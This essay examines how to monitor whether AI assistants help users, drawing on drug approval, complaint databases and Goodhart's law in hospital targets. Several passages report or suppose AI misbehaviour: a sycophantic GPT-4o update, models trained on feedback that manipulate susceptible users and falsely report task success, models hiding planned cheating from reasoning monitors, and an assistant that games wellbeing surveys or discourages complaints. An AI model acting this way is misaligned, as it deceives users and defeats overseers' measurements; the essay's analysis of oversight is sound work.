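The closest precedent for releasing a product first and proving its benefit later is accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. For serious conditions, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in another trial.

In 2011 the FDA used this route to approve Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. Early birth was the surrogate for the outcomes that mattered most, death and serious illness in babies.

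The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. Around 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies whose mothers had received Makena were no healthier. The manufacturer argued, correctly, that the women in this trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, but it had no trial showing that Makena helped babies in any group. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, 12 years after granting it.

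Makena failed to improve even the surrogate in the larger trial, though people often treat the drug as a lesson about surrogates. The first trial's result may have been a fluke, or it may have depended on the unusually high rate of early births in the placebo group. A company with one encouraging trial of an AI tutor or companion should therefore repeat the trial, even if it measured a real outcome.

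Makena also shows why it is risky to leave proof of benefit until after approval. Once American doctors could prescribe it, few pregnant women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers recruited most participants abroad. METR had a similar problem when software developers refused to work without AI. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval, which should make delays in proving benefit less common.

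Despite these faults, accelerated approval did produce an answer about whether Makena worked. The manufacturer had to run a trial that could show the drug did not work, and the FDA could act on the result. Makers of AI assistants generally have no obligation to run such a trial.

### Which differences between drugs and AI can be repaired?

Balendran and colleagues propose adapting five practices from drug safety for AI: evaluation after approval, reports of suspected harm, standard vocabulary, investigation of causes, and clear information for doctors and patients about known problems. They focus on health care but suggest that the ideas apply elsewhere.

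In one respect, AI is easier to investigate than a drug. To find out whether a drug caused a rash, a doctor may stop the drug and then give it again, which can be dangerous. Engineers can rerun an AI system on the same input repeatedly, changing one component at a time. This can show why a chatbot gave bad advice, but not how the advice affected the person who received it.

Balendran and colleagues acknowledge that drugs and AI differ in several ways, including how much an AI's performance depends on where people use it. Four differences matter most for general-purpose assistants.

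A drug has an approved indication, such as high blood pressure, which determines who should be in a trial and what to measure, but an assistant may help the same person with a tax return, a rash and a divorce in one afternoon. Researchers can partly solve this problem by studying one use at a time, such as by measuring exam results for homework help or recovery for health advice. They would have to choose the outcomes in advance, because testing 20 uses against five outcomes each would produce about five statistically significant results at the usual 5% threshold even if the assistant had no effect. Separate studies would also miss effects that build up across uses, such as a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment, so researchers would still need broad measures of how people's lives are going.

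An assistant also has no prescribed dose, but chat logs can help make up for this. They record when people used an assistant and what they asked, whereas a pharmacy record shows only that someone collected some tablets. In the Kaiser study, researchers had to reread the prescription histories of Vioxx users because some were taking two tablets a day and others half a tablet. The difficulty with AI is getting access to the logs and, with users' consent, linking them to outcomes and to their use of other companies' products. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a dose, because ten minutes spent on a recipe is a very different exposure from ten minutes spent on a suicidal crisis.

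Assistants also keep changing, which is a harder problem. A Vioxx tablet was the same in 2004 as in 1999, so evidence from different years could be combined. An assistant may run on a new model every few months, and *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* warns that even a change that looks minor in the code can alter the risk to patients. Companies can record which version each person used and give a new version to a random half of users first. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, would also have manufacturers of some medical AI systems repeat their original tests at intervals, with longer gaps for systems that prove stable.

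These measures work for effects that appear quickly. Repeated tests can detect that a system's answers have got worse, but not whether patients' health has. And if an outcome takes five years to appear, records can't reveal it for a version that was in use for six months. Researchers can then only study features that successive versions share, such as whether an AI tutor gives away answers. Flu vaccines are an encouraging but limited precedent. Manufacturers update them for new strains without repeating the full trials each time, but the updated vaccines are made in the same way and do the same job, while a new AI model may behave quite differently from the last one.

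The hardest difference to repair is that nobody had to show that assistants were beneficial before releasing them. When a regulator finds that a cancer drug damages the heart, it can weigh that harm against the extra months of life seen in trials. For an assistant, there is often no comparable measure of benefit. Even a perfect system for detecting harm would not provide one, because an assistant with no detected harms in ten years might be very helpful or make no difference at all.

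Researchers can still measure the benefit after release, for example with encouragement or deactivation trials. The main obstacle is a lack of authority to require such trials. According to the Paragon Health Institute, the FDA has said that its power to order monitoring after release is limited, even for AI that counts as a medical device, and that it lacks the resources to expand this monitoring much. For an ordinary chatbot, proof of benefit will mostly depend on companies volunteering to run trials whose results might embarrass them, unless governments or large customers insist on such trials.

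## What can complaints and incident reports show?

Makers of AI assistants rarely have to prove that their products help anyone, but people who feel harmed by an assistant can complain. Government agencies collect these complaints, and other organisations collect news reports of accidents and misuse. The records cost little to collect and arrive quickly. They sometimes describe harms that no researcher had thought to measure, but they are much weaker evidence of how common a harm is.

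### What the records contain

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, keeps complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which law enforcement agencies use to direct their investigations. In 2025 the database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* counted 93 complaints about ChatGPT over roughly a year.

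Many of these complaints were ordinary. Some people could not cancel a subscription, and one reported burning skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine. Others were more alarming. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son that his parents were dangerous and that he should not take his medication. She went to the FTC because she could not find a phone number for OpenAI.

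The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors check each submission. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and warns that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026.

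One incident can harm many people. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, scammers used AI-generated videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong and convinced fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. These victims could all be counted under a single entry. They also weren't using an AI assistant, so the case is weak evidence about whether assistants serve their users.

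The FDA's medical device database holds reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, including some that involve AI. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A report might describe software that failed to flag a brain bleed on a scan. The FDA did not design the database around AI, so researchers have to match its reports to a separate list of AI-enabled devices. They will also miss cases in which a doctor trusted a wrong result and people blamed only the doctor.

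### From a count to a rate

If every complaint is genuine and nobody complains twice, then:

complaints = users × share harmed × share of harmed people who complain

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, it harms 1% of them, and 1% of those harmed complain, making 1,000 complaints. A year later there are 2,000 complaints, but the assistant now has 30 million users, so complaints per million users have fallen from 100 to 67. If harmed users are just as likely to complain as before, the share of users harmed has fallen by a third.

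That last condition is fragile. A news story could prompt more reports about an assistant, as it can for a drug, and a reporting button inside the app would make complaining easier. The table shows what happens if the story doubles the share of harmed people who complain, or the button triples it:

| | Users | People harmed | Share who complain | Complaints | Complaints per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
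| First year | 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second year | 30 million | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 67 |
| Second year, with a news story | 30 million | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 133 |
| Second year, with a new button | 30 million | 200,000 | 3% | 6,000 | 200 |

In the last two rows the complaint rate rises, although the assistant has become safer for each user.

Reporting channels already exist for some harms. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a website if a platform has not removed an intimate image within 48 hours. Reports can surge when such a site opens, even if platforms are behaving no worse than before.

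The public records on AI lack a user count suitable for calculating a complaint rate. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo reported on the 93 complaints, but those users were worldwide and the complaints went to an American agency. The companies can calculate a rate more easily because they know how many users they have and receive complaints directly. The FTC has ordered seven chatbot companies to provide monthly statistics on the reports they receive, broken down by topic and age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

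The AI Incident Database has the same weakness. Its total grew by 55% in 2025, but if people's use of AI grew faster than that, incidents per use fell. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

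### When the tendency to complain changes

Even for fraud, where victims often notice that money has gone, officials do not know how much goes unreported. According to FTC figures described in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026), people aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, but the agency estimates that they lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion. Reported losses were therefore between 2.5% and 22% of the estimated total.

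An incomplete record could still reveal a trend if people reported a constant share of problems, but that share can change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about American banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Financial companies are unlikely to have become four times as harmful in two years, so the share of problems reported probably rose.

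Almost all the increase came from complaints about credit reports. The CFPB blames several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms that use complaints as a business tool, influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI tools that can act for a consumer. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* lists a scam that went viral on TikTok as another cause.

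A fraud analyst's blog post, *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (Frank on Fraud), found that 59.3% of the complaint narratives published in 2025 matched another one word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. Copying does not prove a complaint is false, since someone with a real error on their credit report may use a template. But investigators can learn little about individual cases from thousands of identical texts.

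The count may now fall for equally uninformative reasons. Since February 2026, people have had to click through warnings not to complain about a credit report unless they have first disputed it with the credit reporting company. The bureau wants to keep out spurious complaints. The NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that the warnings make it harder for people to get help. The warnings could do both, and a lower total would then partly reflect people with valid complaints giving up.

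### Checking the facts

Complaints about chatbots need checking for some unusual reasons. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted it was programmed to deceive users. Such a confession is poor evidence, because a chatbot can produce one whether or not it is true. Someone in Washington state submitted a complaint described as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it. FedScoop also found complaints from people who had confused cryptocurrency services with Elon Musk's company xAI. Journalists could not verify the accounts because the FTC had removed complainants' names.

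Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could create an ombudsman for AI harms. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints and decides which to uphold. The share upheld can help to explain a change in the total. Suppose that an assistant keeps the same number of users and that its complaints change for one of three reasons:

| | Complaints | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
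| Starting point | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| People send 3,000 copied, baseless complaints | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| A button triples every kind of complaint | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| The assistant harms twice as many people | 1,400 | 800 | 57% |

Baseless complaints lower the share of complaints that are upheld without changing the number upheld. If a new button makes it easier to complain, the number upheld rises but the share stays the same. When both rise, there is more reason to suspect that the assistant has become more harmful.

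In practice, the share of complaints upheld can fall because a complaint button attracts mostly trivial complaints, or because a company settles the strongest cases early and leaves the ombudsman with weaker ones. An ombudsman also cannot investigate harms that nobody reports. The upheld share is only a partial remedy, and it works best alongside the number of upheld complaints per user.

The decision on a complaint also has to be independent of the company. The CFPB publishes how often complaints end in relief, but the companies choose which outcome to record. In 2025 they reported giving money or some other relief in 31% of credit card complaints. A company might refund a customer with a weak case to save trouble, or refuse one with a strong case.

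An ombudsman with access to the conversation could establish whether ChatGPT told the young man in Utah to stop taking his medication. It would be much harder to establish whether he stopped because of what it said, and whether stopping made him more ill.

### Why silence is not evidence of benefit

Complaints are most useful for revealing harms that nobody was looking for. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) mentions that hundreds of users of the companion app Replika reported unwanted sexual advances from it. A developer testing whether a chatbot gives correct answers would not have discovered this. According to Stanford HAI, most AI safety frameworks leave out harms that arise within a user's relationship with a chatbot.

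The Psychiatric Times article gathers many other examples, including chatbots that encouraged self-harm or supported delusions. The article describes itself as "necessarily anecdotal", and some examples come from tests in which a researcher posed as a patient. It is good evidence that chatbots can respond in these ways and a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how often they do.

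A lack of complaints is much less informative, because people who are misled or dependent may not know they have anything to complain about. In the Utah case, the mother complained, not her son. A user in Florida complained about a deep emotional and spiritual bond with ChatGPT only after deciding the experience had been artificial. Before that, the user might have recommended ChatGPT to friends. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

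People also have little reason to complain about a free product that makes no difference to their lives. An AI tutor that taught pupils nothing they would not have learned anyway could receive as few complaints as an excellent one, because the pupils might never notice.

Complaints can become more common because people value a product. Two of the complaints FedScoop published came from Claude subscribers angry that they could not use it as much as they had expected. Another person complained when OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o. They wrote that a psychiatrist had seen improvement while they were using it, and that after losing it they shook uncontrollably and could not eat. This could be evidence of a real benefit, a harmful dependence or both, and the complaint alone is not enough to tell which.

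### What compulsory reporting would add

A lack of reports is better evidence that an AI isn't causing serious harm if companies have to report such harm whether or not the victim complains. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act imposes this duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days to tell the authorities after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

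The duty will have little practical effect for some time. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most ordinary chatbots are not classed as high-risk, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents.

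Suppose a similar duty covered an assistant with 10 million users, and investigators confirmed 50 serious incidents in its first year. Two years later, the assistant had 30 million users and investigators confirmed 60 serious incidents that year. The total rose, but the rate fell from 5 per million users to 2. At the old rate there would have been about 150 incidents, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. If the company searched for incidents equally hard in both years and the users were similar, this would be strong evidence that the assistant had become less dangerous.

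A company can report only the incidents it knows about, so its search for them matters. If a user follows bad medical advice and dies in hospital, the company may never be told that a chatbot was involved. A company that stopped following up worrying conversations would also have fewer incidents to report. This is one reason to link incident reports to usage data, as Stein and colleagues propose. Regulators would also need to check whether companies had missed cases that appear in other records. The Act's separate monitoring duty, in Article 72, may help with this.

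Compulsory reports can sometimes establish a benefit too. For example, researchers can compare the injury crashes reported for robotaxis with an estimate for human drivers. Preventing injuries is a large part of the purpose of a safer car, so causing fewer injuries than human drivers would have is itself a benefit. Most uses of chatbots have no equivalent benchmark. Even if an assistant had no serious incidents, its incident reports would not show whether the pupils who used it had learned any mathematics.

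## What happens when an indicator becomes a target?

A company that has to report serious incidents can improve its record by making its assistant safer or by putting less effort into finding incidents. Companies face a similar choice with any outcome indicator once profits, bonuses or permission to sell depend on it.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is usually stated more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the same problem at around the same time, and added that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thought achievement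 tests were a useful guide to what pupils had learned under normal teaching, but that making test scores the goal would make them a worse guide and harm the teaching too.

If an AI assistant's maker tries to raise scores on a wellbeing survey, Goodhart's version implies that the survey might no longer show whether the assistant helps people. Campbell's implies that the effort to raise scores might make the assistant itself worse.

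### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart needs no cheating at all. Suppose a school authority tries out many AI tutors and buys the one with the highest score. Each score is partly the tutor's real benefit and partly luck, such as having been tested on a keen class:

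score = benefit + noise

If benefit and noise are independent, follow bell curves and each have a variance of 100, then for a tutor that scores 30 points above average:

expected lead in benefit = 30 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 15 points

The winner is still the best choice, but only half of its lead is likely to be real, so the authority should expect half the improvement that the score indicated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can correct for the noise.

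The correction works less well if a few errors are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than extreme benefits, higher scores can go with lower benefits among the top scorers. Suppose ten of 1,000 tutors have leaked the test questions, which adds 100 points to their scores. Those ten will take the top ten places, although on average they are no better than the rest. The next ten will be about 19 points better than average.

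Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Most people who worry less about their health after talking to a chatbot are probably better off, so a company might train its chatbot to reduce worry as much as possible. The chatbot would also reassure a man with a sudden headache, who needs to be worried enough to go to hospital. This failure is hard to anticipate because the measure works well up to the point where it abruptly fails.

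Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure without changing what normally links it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a program that grades an AI's answers may learn to reward length. An AI trained to score well on that program's grading will then write longer answers that are no more useful. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades.

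In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal manipulates the indicator. A company paid according to its users' wellbeing could survey only people who had happily used its assistant for a year. The AI could also be the adversary, if it worked out how evaluators calculated its score and acted to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely to appear in its experiments, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough, and warns that its results might stop holding once models become capable enough.

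### Penalties for hospital readmissions

Hospitals have lived with outcome targets for much longer than AI companies. In 2010 the US Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which penalises hospitals if unusually many patients return within 30 days of going home. It began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the penalties started in October 2012. They can reach 3% of everything a hospital receives from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, according to Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*

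The official readmission rate leaves out patients whom a hospital keeps "under observation", often on the same ward and with the same staff as admitted patients. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, found that the official rate for the three penalized conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, from about 22%. When they included observation stays, the rate fell by only 0.66 points, no more than for conditions without penalties. This does not prove that hospitals were gaming the measure, because other Medicare rules also encouraged observation stays.

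Economists disagree about how much the penalty achieved. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty. About half of the decrease came from better care, and the rest from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. Ziedan and Kaestner used another method and found little effect. They cite data showing that 53% of hospitals received a penalty in all of the first five years, which they attribute largely to differences between patients that the penalty formula doesn't account for.

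A more serious dispute is whether patients died because hospitals avoided readmitting them. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of leaving hospital had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme. It rose by 0.49 points after Congress announced the programme and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began. Both later increases were two to three deaths per 1,000 patients larger than the earlier trend would predict. Pneumonia deaths followed a similar pattern, mainly among patients who had not been readmitted.

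However, the same study found that deaths after heart attacks fell when the programme was announced. When the researchers counted deaths within 45 days of arriving at hospital, instead of within 30 days of leaving, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the trend in monthly death rates changed and concluded that there was no evidence of harm. After the announcement, the death rate among discharged heart failure patients rose 0.006 percentage points a month faster than before (95% confidence interval 0.002 slower to 0.015 faster). Over the 30 months before the penalties began, this range would add up to a death rate between 0.06 points lower and 0.45 points higher than the earlier trend. The study therefore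 could have missed an increase like the one Wadhera and colleagues reported.

The programme's leading defender is MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicare and recommended such penalties in 2008. MedPAC's *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has succeeded for beneficiaries* argues that hospitals were increasingly treating milder heart failure without admitting people, so the patients they did admit were sicker. After adjusting for this, MedPAC found that deaths had fallen. MedPAC later discovered that it had understated readmissions in 2016, but Stensland's *MedPAC evaluation of Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019) reported that the conclusion about deaths still held.

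Such adjustments are reliable only if hospitals record illness the same way over time. Sabbatini and colleagues cite several studies that attribute at least half of the early fall in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses. It is therefore still unclear whether the programme caused deaths. The readmission rate cannot be used to determine this, because a hospital can lower it either by caring for patients better or by turning sick people away.

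### England's four-hour target

In 2004 England began requiring hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours. Managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. At first, long waits became much less common. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* describes how the government cut the target to 95% in 2010 and how hospitals nationally have missed the lower target since July 2015.

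Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, described the English system as combining targets with "an element of terror", and compared it to the Soviet Union. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* argues that gaming makes good results impossible to interpret. When a hospital reports meeting a target, the public cannot tell whether all is well or the hospital has neglected something nobody measures.

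Researchers can sometimes detect the gaming itself. New Zealand had a similar target of six hours, or 360 minutes, for emergency department stays. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* compared hospitals by looking at stays recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes. About 10% of these should be exactly 360 minutes long. If the figure is 40%, staff have probably been rounding down.

Yet the English target seems to have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated the target's effects from the unusually large number of patients who left just before the four-hour limit. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors also gave them more treatment and admitted more of them, partly to meet the target, but their mortality fell by 14%. Mortality over the year after the visit fell less, from 9% to 8.7%. According to IFS's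 *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, this amounted to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

A target can therefore benefit people even while it makes the measure less trustworthy. But the researchers could not have established the benefit from the recorded waiting times alone. They also needed death records, which were not part of the target.

### Facebook in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2025

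In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives. The company cited research suggesting that people felt better when they interacted with others and worse when they scrolled passively. It was willing to lose some engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

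Facebook could not measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted interactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing leaked documents, that the ranking system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Angry arguments also produce long comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the ranking change was rewarding outrage. Some European political parties told the company they had made their posts more negative in response to the change.

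This was partly causal Goodhart, because comments had correlated with wellbeing when they came from friends catching up, and partly adversarial Goodhart, because publishers and political parties adapted to the formula. Facebook replied that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions. The leaked documents are good evidence that the score rewarded the wrong things, but they do not show how the change affected the average user's wellbeing.

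OpenAI made a similar mistake with a more direct signal. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

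The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but measuring what users like will not reveal when a model has learned to win their approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement or praise, and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The risk probably extends beyond ChatGPT, since Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations.

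### When the product talks to the people who answer the survey

An AI assistant can persuade people to describe their experiences differently, because it talks to the same people who later answer the survey. A painkiller cannot persuade patients to describe their pain differently, although a hospital can change its figures by reclassifying patients. There are at least three ways an assistant could raise its score without helping people.

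An assistant could change its users' survey answers without improving their lives. Suppose it does nothing for them except often remind them how much progress they have made together, and their average reported life satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.2. A real improvement of 0.2 points would produce the same survey result. A randomised trial could show that the assistant caused the higher answers, but not that the users were better off.

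An assistant could also change the standards people use to judge their lives. A lonely man may report greater satisfaction once a chatbot has convinced him that few people his age have close friends. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues that suggests chatbots can shift such standards. People assigned to more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. Their friends presumably had not changed, but may have seemed less agreeable than the chatbot.

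Finally, an assistant could discourage people from complaining. If a user asks whether a bad answer is worth reporting, the assistant might reply that the problem was probably a misunderstanding. Complaints would fall, and nobody outside the conversation would know why.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, so none of this requires an AI that intends to deceive. For the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some models learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use, or to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else.

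The experiment used simulated users and small models, so it does not show how often commercial assistants do this. But it illustrates why an average score can easily miss the behavior. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test on 1,000 typical users would include only about 20 of them, while a service with a billion users would have 20 million.

The problem is harder because some influence on people's standards is desirable. A good therapist, for example, may help a client expect less of himself and feel better as a result. If an AI changes what someone wants, it is unclear whether evaluators should judge the result by the old wishes or the new ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible answers in a 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They found that each one either gave the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too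 cautious.

In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but does much less for goals that they can't. One of his examples contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life. At first, people's reported satisfaction and their lives improve together. As AI gets better at raising the measure, more of the gains come from influencing what people report and believe, and this becomes harder for people to notice because they rely on AI to understand what is happening. Surveys and official statistics could then keep improving while people's lives got worse.

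Christiano's essay argues its case without data, and the four-hour target is a partial counterexample because patients still benefited even though hospitals gamed it under heavy pressure. Institutions also replace measures that stop working. To do so with AI, they will need to keep some evidence that AI has not influenced. Death certificates, for example, will be much harder to distort than answers to questions about loneliness. Institutions will also need to correct a bad measure faster than the AI learns to exploit the next one.

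### Training AI on wellbeing scores

Some researchers want to make wellbeing a target deliberately. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would use the answers first to evaluate the AI and later, "where validated", to train it.

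Researchers have described three kinds of training signal. The cheapest would score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's perspective. A more expensive method would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The most expensive would compare whole conversations by their actual results and favour those that left people with less regret.

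Their best argument is that AI companies are already optimising for something. A company that keeps wellbeing out of training may still train on approval, and the GPT-4o update showed that this can make a model sycophantic. Someone who repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest likes them will probably approve of reassurance each time. Only a longer-term measure could show that months of reassurance kept them from facing the truth.

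Anderson and colleagues reply to several objections, including that follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive and that the AI might become paternalistic. They do not discuss the objection that training on a measure could destroy its value as evidence. If a company trains its assistant to produce high scores on a life satisfaction questionnaire, a later rise in those scores could mean that the assistant has learned to help people or to influence their answers.

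People who hold the opposing view would keep outcome measures out of training for this reason. OpenAI researchers made a similar argument in 2025 about the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When they penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They recommended leaving the reasoning largely free of such pressure so that it would remain useful for monitoring.

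Ruan and colleagues are between the two camps. They want human flourishing to become a "governing objective function" for AI, but they say their proposed index is not a ready-made reward function and needs field trials and independent validation first.

The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because a company does not have to train on every measure it has. It could train on users' regret a month later while an outside body examined their friendships, exam results and health. Evaluators have to keep the measure itself out of training, not just some users' data, because an assistant that has learned to make people answer a questionnaire more cheerfully will probably have the same effect on users whose answers the company never used.

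A measure can become a target even if it is kept out of training. If a company tests 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest wellbeing score, it is selecting for that score. Part of that version's lead will be noise, and part may arise because it happens to influence how people answer the wellbeing questions. Selecting this way puts much less pressure on the measure than training on millions of conversations, but the pressure grows each time the company looks at the results.

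### How well the defences work

Withholding an indicator is most useful against deliberate gaming, since a company cannot easily optimise for a questionnaire it has never seen. This protection weakens as results become public and companies learn what evaluators look for. Even before then it is incomplete, because an assistant that makes people more positive in general will also raise their scores on the withheld questions.

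Random audits can reveal whether a company has collected its data honestly. Suppose a company's in-app survey finds an average life satisfaction of 7.5. Auditors then interview 500 randomly chosen current and former users and get an average of 7.1. With a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error on the auditors' figure is about 0.18 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The company may have surveyed only its happiest users. But an audit can't detect whether the assistant has changed what people sincerely believe about their lives, because they will give the auditors the same answer they gave the app.

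Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. In the example of the AI tutors, half of a 30-point lead was real. If the authority averaged four separate tests, each as noisy as the original, the variance of the noise would fall from 100 to 25:

expected lead in benefit = 30 × 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 24 points

If all four tests shared the same error, averaging them would not reduce it, and the real lead would still be only 15 points. Ten wellbeing questionnaires filled in by the same person therefore protect less than they appear to, since an assistant that encourages cheerful answers could affect all ten. A better set would be one questionnaire, one exam taken without AI and one interview with a relative who does not use the assistant.

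The strongest defence is to use records that the AI cannot influence, though few are entirely free of its influence. A health chatbot that talks people out of going to hospital will reduce admissions whether or not they needed to go, much as American hospitals reduced readmissions by not formally admitting people. Deaths are less prone to this kind of distortion, but they are rare, take a long time to count and have little to do with most of what people use assistants for. Any record of friendship, confidence or a sense of purpose may have to depend on what somebody says, and the best available check may be to ask people who know the user but don't use the assistant themselves.

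## What would a convincing monitoring programme look like?

No single indicator measures what matters, gives results quickly and resists distortion, so a monitoring programme has to combine several. Suppose a company has an assistant with 100 million adult users, who use it for work, study, health questions and companionship. A convincing programme would have a real chance of showing that the assistant does not benefit them.

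### Decisions to publish in advance

A programme that measures dozens of outcomes will probably find something favourable by luck. To stop anyone from picking out the lucky results, researchers should publish four decisions before they collect any data:

- Which outcomes count. They could choose life satisfaction, loneliness, the score on a test of work skills taken without AI, and emergency hospital admissions. Only the first two depend on what users say about themselves.
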